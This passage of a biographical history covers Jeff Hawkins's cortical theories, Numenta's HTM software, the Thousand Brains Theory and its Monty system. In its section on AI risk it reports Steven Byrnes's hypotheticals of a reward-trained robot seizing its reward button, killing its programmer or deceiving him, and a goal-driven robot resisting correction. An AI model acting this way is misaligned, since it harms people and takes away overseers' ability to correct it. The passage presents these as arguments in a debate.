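Many parts of Hawkins's theory were older. The physiologist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed the common cortical algorithm and the column as its unit. Autoassociative memory was decades old, as was Donald Hebb's rule that connections strengthen between cells that are active together. Tai Sing Lee and David Mumford had suggested that signals going up and down the cortex might combine evidence with expectation according to the laws of probability, and Karl Friston was working along similar lines. Hawkins's contribution was more the synthesis than any single part. He put sequence memory into every region of the hierarchy, made prediction the purpose of the arrangement, and tried to identify which cells in which layers did each job.

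The book brought Hawkins attention from AI researchers and neuroscientists. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, told readers of DynaPsych not to be put off by Hawkins's wealth, since he was a serious and innovative thinker. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published Hawkins's *Response to reviews by Feldman, Perlis, Taylor* (2005). In 2007 he gave a lecture at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting, according to BrainFacts' *Neuroscience*. The lecture was part of a series on neuroscience and society, so the invitation shows that neuroscientists found him interesting, but not that they accepted his theory.

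A serious scientific objection was that the framework had no mathematics. The book described in words what each region did, which left room for the theory to fit almost any result. George and Hawkins (2009) acknowledge in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* that the book presented the theory without the rigour of a mathematical formulation. The mathematics came from Dileep George, a doctoral student in engineering at Stanford who had begun working with Hawkins in 2003. George saw that the framework could be restated in terms of Bayesian probability, the mathematics of revising beliefs as evidence comes in, and then run on a computer. His prototype recognised line drawings of 50 different objects whatever their size or position, even when the drawings were distorted or noisy.

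### Numenta

Hawkins, George and Donna Dubinsky launched Numenta on 24 March 2005. The name comes from *mentis*, a form of the Latin word for mind, as Singer (2005) explains in *Palm/Handspring Creators Venture Into The Brain*. Dubinsky became chief executive and George principal engineer. Hawkins supplied the theory and kept his job as chief technology officer of palmOne, as Palm was then called. Dubinsky warned in PalmInfocenter's *Jeff Hawkins Forms New Neuroscience Company* that commercial products might be several years away.

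Hawkins told the Computer History Museum in 2007 that he had started Numenta to spread his scientific ideas, not because he wanted another business. He said that academic scientists introduce, test and challenge ideas slowly, whereas people in Silicon Valley try a new idea almost immediately and either drop it or pursue it very hard. He thought he might get 50 scientists to work on the theory if he kept to science, but might get 10,000 engineers if he turned it into a successful technology.

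This was a reasonable way to get a method tested, but engineers test whether a method is useful. A useful program may have little to do with the brain, as Hawkins's handwriting recogniser had shown. The theory could also be right about the brain while competitors' methods worked better on the computers of the day.

### George's version of hierarchical temporal memory

Numenta called its technology hierarchical temporal memory, or HTM. *Toward a Universal Cortical Algorithm* (2014) explains that the name covers two rather different designs. The first, George's, is a tree of identical units called nodes. Each node at the bottom receives a small patch of the input, and each node higher up receives the outputs of several below it.

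A node learns in two stages. It first stores coincidences, patterns that occur together across its inputs. In practice, a random selection of them is enough. It then records which coincidences tend to follow which, and divides them into groups whose members often occur one after another. Each group is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each step from one to the next. Grouping by time rests on the idea that the causes of sensations change more slowly than the sensations themselves. A corner drifting across a patch of the retina produces different patterns from moment to moment, though it is the same corner. By grouping these patterns, the node learns to treat them as one thing without anyone labelling them.

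The tree then recognizes an input by passing probabilities up and down. If one of a node's coincidences pairs a chain in its left child with a chain in its right child, and the children score those chains at 0.8 and 0.5, the node multiplies the two and scores the coincidence at 0.4. It does this for all its coincidences, adjusts the scores according to what each chain makes likely after the previous input, and sends its parent a score for every chain. The downward pass is a numerical version of the downward prediction in *On Intelligence*. The parent sends the node its own probabilities for the node's chains, and the node works out which coincidences these imply and passes the result to its children.

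The mathematics met the complaint about rigour, but two neuroscientists, Hegdé and Felleman, had also objected that the Bayesian approach was "not yet a neural model", because it described what the brain might compute without explaining how its cells did so. The objection was awkward for Hawkins, who had told the TED audience that an account of the brain is no theory unless it explains the wiring. George and Hawkins answered it in their 2009 paper. They worked out what connections the equations would require, compared them with the known anatomy of the cortical layers, and proposed which layer performs each calculation. They used the resulting circuit to simulate an illusion in which people see the edge of a shape where the picture has no line. In the simulation, the higher level recognised the shape, and its feedback filled in the missing edge.

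The researchers already knew the anatomy when they drew the circuit, so its agreement with the anatomy is not strong evidence for it. They said that the circuit would need revision as data came in, and that it did not yet cover attention, timing or movement.

Numenta released its software to researchers in March 2007, as Modha noted in *Archives for 2007*. George and Hawkins report that HTM networks identified speakers by voice and learned a model of human movement from motion-capture data. They also report that outside groups applied the networks to image retrieval and power-system security, but they give no accuracy figures for any of these uses. In 2010 George left to found Vicarious, an AI start-up. He seems to have kept believing in the original idea, since he told The Register's *Inside a big bet on future machine intelligence* (2014) that Hawkins was "largely right" in the book.

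### The cells-and-columns version

In the year George left, Numenta released a new HTM that dropped the Bayesian equations and modelled individual cells. Hawkins and his colleague Subutai Ahmad later set out the biology in *Why Neurons Have Thousands of Synapses* (2015). A typical cell in the neocortex has thousands of connections, but only the few near its body can make it fire. The paper proposes that the rest in effect let the cell predict its own activity. When one of the cell's distant branches detects a familiar pattern of activity among neighbouring cells, it primes the cell to fire sooner without making it fire. *Neuroscience-Inspired Algorithms for the Predictive Maintenance of Manufacturing Systems* (2021) accordingly gives an HTM cell three states: inactive, predictive and active.

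The cells are arranged in mini-columns, thin stacks of cells that all respond to the same input. Any input activates only a small fraction of the mini-columns. Two such sparse patterns rarely overlap much by chance, so the network can recognise a pattern even when part of it is missing or noisy. This part of the model draws on Kanerva's work.

Which cells fire in an active mini-column depends on whether the network predicted the input. If no cell is primed, they all fire. If one is primed, it fires slightly before the others and inhibits them, so only that cell becomes active. In a network that has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, the letter B activates the same mini-columns in both sequences, but a different cell in each mini-column depending on whether A or X came before. Those cells prime different cells for C, which in turn predict D in one case and Y in the other. The active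 cells therefore encode the first letter, so it doesn't have to be stored separately. With only three active mini-columns of four cells each, a network could represent B in 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, different contexts.

The larger the share of active mini-columns that had no primed cells, the more unexpected the input. HTM could therefore learn the normal pattern in a stream of measurements and flag departures from it, much as a person notices a misplaced doorknob. Anomaly detection became its main practical use. Numenta sold a product called Grok that monitored computer servers in this way, and in 2015 the company published an open benchmark for comparing anomaly detectors.

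Despite the name, the network in these papers models a single layer of cells. The working technology no longer included the hierarchy that had been central to the explanation in *On Intelligence*.

### HTM and deep learning

HTM competed with deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers and is only loosely based on biology. The contest could still seem open in 2014, when The Register compared HTM with the deep belief networks of Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google. It noted that Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, had reportedly mentioned both in a 2010 talk on viable routes to general AI. The Register suggested that Numenta's technology might beat that of Google, Facebook and Microsoft, though some academics it consulted were suspicious of Hawkins's ideas. Hawkins dismissed the units in Hinton's networks as "not even close" to real neurons.

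Hawkins was right about the neurons, but buyers wanted results. Numenta's own paper, *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2015), compared HTM with four established methods, including ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting technique, and LSTM, a neural network with a built-in memory that was then popular for speech and text. HTM's predictions were about as accurate as theirs, and it had the practical advantages of learning continuously from a stream of data and needing no labelled examples. This was a modest result for ten years' work, given that HTM's inventors ran the test themselves, on the kind of problem that suited it best. Meanwhile deep learning was making rapid progress in recognising images and speech, where HTM had no comparable results.

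Deep learning's later success also refuted one of the book's main claims, that building AI requires understanding the brain. A *Book Review* on an online forum counts nine places in the prologue and first chapter where Hawkins says this. He was closer to right about prediction, because today's language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, the same test he gave his TED audience in 2003, though they do it with the kind of artificial neuron he had dismissed.

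HTM kept a small following among researchers. The 2021 work on predictive maintenance applied it to factory machinery, and efforts to speed it up continued in *Enhancing Biologically Inspired Hierarchical Temporal Memory with Hardware-Accelerated Reflex Memory* (2025). *Sequence learning, prediction, and replay in networks of spiking neurons* (2021) rebuilt the algorithm from more realistic model neurons so that experimenters could check it against brain recordings. This work was still needed 17 years after *On Intelligence*, which suggests that the 10,000 engineers would have settled little about the cortex even if they had come.

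HTM also still lacked movement, one of the omissions George and Hawkins had listed in 2009. An HTM network received its input passively, whereas a person learns what a coffee cup is by moving a hand over it. Hawkins built his next theory, the Thousand Brains Theory, around learning through movement.

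## A Thousand Brains, the nonprofit project and Hawkins's present role, 2016–2026

In *A Thousand Brains* (2021), Hawkins traces his next theory to a day in 2016 when he was holding a coffee cup and noticed that he could predict what his finger would feel before it reached the rim or the handle. He reasoned that to do this, his brain had to know where the finger was on the cup. The finger's position relative to his body would not be enough, because the cup can be turned. He concluded that the patch of cortex that receives input from the finger tracks the finger's location in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the cup.

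HTM stored sequences, so it could predict only what usually came next. A column that stores each sensation with its location can also predict what the finger will feel after a movement it has never made. This process of moving a sensor and linking each sensation to where it occurred is called sensorimotor learning.

### Recognising a cup by touch

*A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui, 2017) explains the idea with the example of a person who reaches into a black box and tries to identify the object inside. In the example, the person knows only three objects: a cup, a soup can and a bowl.

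A single finger first touches a smooth curved wall. In the model, a column has an input layer, which combines the sensation with its location, and an output layer, whose active cells represent the object. The curved wall fits the can, the cup and the bowl, so the output layer activates the patterns for all three at once. The finger then moves upwards, and the column uses a copy of the motor command to update the location. It predicts a flat lid if the object is the can, or an open rim if it is the cup or the bowl. The finger touches an open rim, which rules out the can. It then moves again and touches a handle, which leaves only the cup.

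When several fingers touch an object, each finger has its own column. The thumb's column might have narrowed the object down to the cup or the can, and the index finger's column to the cup or the bowl. The columns then agree on one object through what Hawkins calls voting. Long connections between their output layers let cells that represent the same object reinforce one another, and the cells with the most support suppress the rest. Only the cup has support from both columns, so both settle on it without the fingers having to move again.

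The researchers simulated the process with up to 500 artificial objects, each a list of ten features at ten locations. In one trial a single column needed 11 touches to identify an object, while three columns needed four. A single column could learn 400 objects before it began to make mistakes. Extra columns added little to this capacity and mainly reduced the number of touches needed. An ideal recogniser that had the features but not their locations needed many more touches and could never tell some of the objects apart.

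These results show that the mechanism works if each column has a location signal. Hawkins and his colleagues had supplied that signal ready-made and admitted they did not know how the cortex would calculate it.

### Grid cells and the Thousand Brains Theory

Hawkins, Lewis and colleagues proposed an answer based on grid cells in *A Framework for Intelligence and Cortical Function Based on Grid Cells* (2019). Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region next to the hippocampus. Each one fires when an animal reaches any of many points arranged in a triangular grid across the floor. One cell's firing therefore fits many places, but grid cells come in groups with different spacings, and the groups together identify a single place. If each group can distinguish 20 positions before its pattern repeats, ten groups can distinguish 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. The cells track the animal's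 position even in the dark, using a copy of its motor commands.

In 2019, Hawkins and his colleagues proposed that every cortical column contains cells of this kind. In their account, a fingertip explores a cup as a rat explores a room, and the column learns what is at each location on the cup.

The researchers also proposed displacement cells, which represent the offset between two reference frames, such as those of a cup and the logo printed on it. This would spare a column from relearning the logo point by point on every cup. Displacement cells could also explain how a column learns objects with moving parts. When someone opens a stapler, the offset between its top and its base changes in a regular sequence, which a column can learn. Displacement cells were purely a prediction, whereas grid cells were well documented in the entorhinal cortex.

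Hawkins and his colleagues argued that columns at every level of the cortex learn whole objects. On the usual view, the lowest regions detect simple features such as edges, and only regions near the top of the hierarchy recognise whole objects. If Hawkins and his colleagues were right, the brain would have hundreds and probably thousands of models of a cup, some learned by touch and some by sight, which is why they called their proposal the Thousand Brains Theory. They kept a hierarchy, but in their version the first visual region might recognise very small letters and pass on complete letters instead of edges. Larger letters might be recognisable only further up.

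### Evidence and objections

The wiring of the cortex fits the 2017 model fairly well. Layer 4 receives sensory input and makes no long sideways connections, but the layers just above it do, as voting requires. About 45 percent of the connections onto layer 4 come from layer 6, where the model places the location signal. Some visual cells respond to an edge only when it belongs to a particular side of a larger object, which suggests that even early regions register more than isolated features. But the researchers knew most of this when they designed the model. They had also hoped to find a second copy of the circuit in layers 6 and 5, but reported that layer 5 often fires at the same time as layer 6 or slightly earlier, which is the wrong order.

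In a more independent test, Long and Zhang (2021) recorded 2,025 cells in the part of the rat cortex that handles touch. Their paper, *A novel somatosensory spatial navigation system outside the hippocampal formation*, classified 72 of the cells, or 3.6 percent, as grid cells, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. Hawkins had predicted grid cells in this kind of region, where few people expected them.

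However, these cells track the rat's own position in the room. A 2022 review, *Are Grid-Like Representations a Component of All Perception and Cognition?*, notes that such activity can persist in darkness or after researchers trim the rat's whiskers. It was still unknown whether the cells also respond to what the animal sees or touches. The finding therefore supports the claim that grid cells exist outside the entorhinal cortex, but not the more important claim that they locate a sensor on an object.

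In *Is Thousand Brains Theory wrong?*, a thread on Numenta's forum, a critic raised the fusiform face area, a region that specialises in faces. People with damage there may lose the ability to recognise faces, which seems odd if models of everything are spread throughout the cortex. Hawkins replied that the theory never included a model of every object in every column. Many columns model cups, he said, but they are a small share of the total. His best guess was that columns in the face area use the common mechanism but start with part of a face model already wired in. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made a uniform cortex attractive.

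The critic also asked how someone can see an object's texture and then recognise it by hand if each column has its own model. Hawkins answered that voting connects the senses, and that the conventional alternative, one final model in one place, does not work. The critic was not satisfied, and objected that nobody could refute the prediction of grid cells everywhere, since they might always turn up in the next place researchers look. That is true of the prediction in its broadest form, but an experimenter could record from the touch cortex while an animal handles a familiar object, and look for cells tied to locations on it. If careful recordings kept failing to find any, that would seriously weaken the theory.

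Neuroscientists do not agree that columns have a function. *The Thalamus as a Blackboard for Perception and Planning* (2021) calls the question of how the brain combines "what" and "where" unsettled. It proposes that the thalamus acts as a shared workspace where the columns' overlapping models are reconciled. Hawkins instead attributes this reconciliation to direct connections between columns.

### The book and its case on AI risk

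*A Thousand Brains* has a foreword by the biologist Richard Dawkins and three parts, on the brain, machine intelligence and the future of humanity. In the first part, Hawkins extends reference frames to abstract thought, suggesting that a mathematician or a historian arranges ideas in a reference frame and that thinking is a kind of movement through it. This is the theory's most ambitious claim and the one with the least evidence.

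His argument about AI risk builds on a distinction from his TED talk, in which goals come from the older parts of the brain and not from the neocortex. A machine neocortex would therefore be like a map, which can show the way to a town but has no goals. Engineers would have to add goals deliberately, and Hawkins sees no reason for them to add greed or a desire to dominate. He also doubts that such a machine could suddenly make itself vastly more intelligent, because learning about the world takes time. On this view, the machine would be harmless in itself, and the danger would come from how people used it.

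Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who is sympathetic to much of Hawkins's account of the cortex, thinks this misses the hard part. Hawkins accepts that a useful robot needs some source of motivation, but nobody knows how to write one that reliably produces the intended goals. In *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a 2021 discussion on Numenta's forum, Byrnes imagines a programmer who trains a robot by pressing a "good" button. The robot might learn to value the programmer's approval, the programmer's act of pressing the button, or simply the button being pressed. In the last case, it might kill the programmer and press the button itself. Even a robot that valued approval might deceive the programmer if it expected not to be caught. Byrnes knew of no way to tell in advance which goal would result.

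Harmless goals can also produce harmful ones. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from changing that goal, because with a different one it would not fetch the coffee. Hawkins knew a version of this argument from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which he discussed at a Numenta research meeting. He summarised Russell as saying that a machine with an objective will always find a way to prevent people from stopping it. Byrnes thought "always" was too strong, since a machine could have the objective of doing whatever its overseer wants. But someone would still have to work out how to give it that objective.

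The writer and podcaster Sam Harris asked Hawkins similar questions in July 2021, in Harris's *The Future of Intelligence*. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a critical commentary on the conversation, Hawkins said that people could put bad things into computers, just as they could make bad cars, but "we don't do that." He added that he worried about it a lot and did not want to do something stupid. This answers the fear that engineers will build in bad motives on purpose, but not Byrnes's concern that well-meaning engineers could still produce a machine with the wrong goal.

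The book also has a chapter called "Why There Is No 'I' in AI", and in Life with Machines' *AI Isn't Intelligent* Hawkins again dismissed deep learning as fancy pattern matching. That view has become hard to defend since November 2026, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Hawkins could still say that Claude did not learn about the world by moving through it, but he would then come close to defining intelligence as being built like a brain.

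### Numenta turns to language models

Meanwhile, Numenta's own business had come to depend on deep learning. In 2023 it launched the Numenta Platform for Intelligent Computing, or NuPIC, reusing the name of its old HTM software. The new NuPIC ran large language models on CPUs, the ordinary processors in every server, so customers did not need expensive graphics chips. Numenta borrowed the idea of sparse activity from its brain research. If most of the numbers in a network are zero, a processor can skip much of the arithmetic. Numenta released version 2.0 in 2024.

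In January 2025 Numenta announced that it would keep its deep-learning business and move its work on the Thousand Brains Theory into a separate nonprofit. The company had 20 employees at the time, and Subutai Ahmad, Hawkins's longtime co-author, was its chief executive. The state of the business in 2026 is unclear.

### The Thousand Brains Project

Numenta launched the Thousand Brains Project in 2024, partly with money from the Gates Foundation. That November it released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it, including in commercial products. It also promised not to enforce its related patents. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) presented the work as both an alternative and a complement to deep learning.

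Viviane Clay, a scientist with a background in neuroscience and machine learning, became executive director of the independent nonprofit, which had seven full-time employees. Tech Jobs for Good lists it as fully remote, with 10 to 24 staff.

The project's software is called Monty, after Vernon Mountcastle. It consists of sensor modules, a motor system and learning modules, which act as cortical columns. Monty does not simulate neurons. A learning module stores an object as a set of points in a reference frame, each with a location, a surface orientation and features such as colour.

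To recognise an object, a module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each consists of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and a score. When the sensor moves by *v*, the module updates the location *x* in every hypothesis:

*x*(new) = *x*(old) + *R*⁻¹*v*

Here *R* is the object's hypothesized rotation, and *R*⁻¹ undoes it to align the movement with the stored model. The module then compares the new sensation with the points stored near that location. A match raises the hypothesis's score. A mismatch in surface orientation can lower it, but a mismatch in colour cannot, because a mug painted blue is still a mug. Monty stops when one hypothesis scores high enough above the rest, or after a fixed number of steps.

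Monty can also choose where to move its sensor. If the leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, it lines up the two models, finds the point on the mug farthest from any point on the can, usually on the handle, and moves the sensor there.

In the 2017 model, columns voted only on which object they were sensing. Monty's modules must also agree on the object's location and orientation, so two fingers touching mug-like surfaces do not automatically count as evidence of a mug.

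### How well Monty works

Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 common household objects in a simulator. Monty had to name each object and work out its rotation using a sensor that covered only a small patch of the surface at a time. During training, the researchers presented each object in 14 rotations and gave Monty its name and orientation every time.

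| Test condition | Correctly identified (%) | Median rotation error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations seen in training | 98.6 | 0 |
| Noise added to the sensor | 95.1 | 3 |
| New rotations | 93.0 | 4.5 |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1 | 6 |
| The same, with every object blue | 73.1 | 7 |

The last result is impressive, because many of the objects have similar shapes and Monty had never seen them in the wrong colour. Choosing where to look helped less than one might expect. In a separate test with a sensor that followed the surface like a finger, it raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 percent and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. Adding modules that could vote cut the number of steps much more and left accuracy about the same.

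The researchers compared Monty with vision transformers, a standard kind of neural network for images. They trained one from scratch on the same objects and fine-tuned another that had been pre-trained on 14 million images. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50 percent correctly and the network trained from scratch about 30 percent. The pre-trained network matched Monty at naming objects but was worse at judging their rotation. When the objects came one at a time, the pre-trained network forgot earlier ones as it learned new ones, while Monty forgot very little. Monty also needed about 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations for training than the pre-trained network.

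That last figure includes all of the network's pre-training, which engineers do once and can then reuse for many other tasks. The researchers also trained the network without data augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of images, so that both systems learned from the same views. They restricted Monty too, by fixing its viewpoint, and said they were not trying to show that it was better than every other learning system.

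Leadholm and his colleagues acknowledge that their work most closely resembles methods that robots use to locate themselves on a map, but they did not test Monty against any of them. Such a comparison would have been a harder and better test of what the Thousand Brains Theory adds, because those methods also build explicit spatial models.

Monty's task was also narrow, limited to single, motionless, simulated objects, and the researchers left learning without labels for later. The computation needed for recognition rises in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows, which would be a serious problem for a machine that had to know thousands. In this paper Monty could not yet represent objects made of other objects, or objects that move. By December 2025 the Thousand Brains Project's *The Legend of Monty* (2025) listed models of composite objects, a robot hackathon and work on ultrasound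 among the project's milestones. The 2025 paper names medical ultrasound in places with few resources as a possible use.

### Hawkins's present role

Hawkins was still Numenta's chief scientist in 2022, according to Dementia Researcher. Since the nonprofit became independent in January 2025, he has been its research advisor and a board member. He also kept his seat on Numenta's board.

The Thousand Brains Project, whose executive director is Clay, had already left Numenta when the Computer History Museum wrote in its profile of Hawkins as a 2026 Fellow that he "leads" the project "at Numenta". He leads it only in the sense that it builds on his theory and he still helps to set its direction. He is a co-author of the Monty paper, and in the project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025) he presented its goals for 2026, which were to expand the community, turn Monty into a platform that others can build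 on, and add to what it can do.
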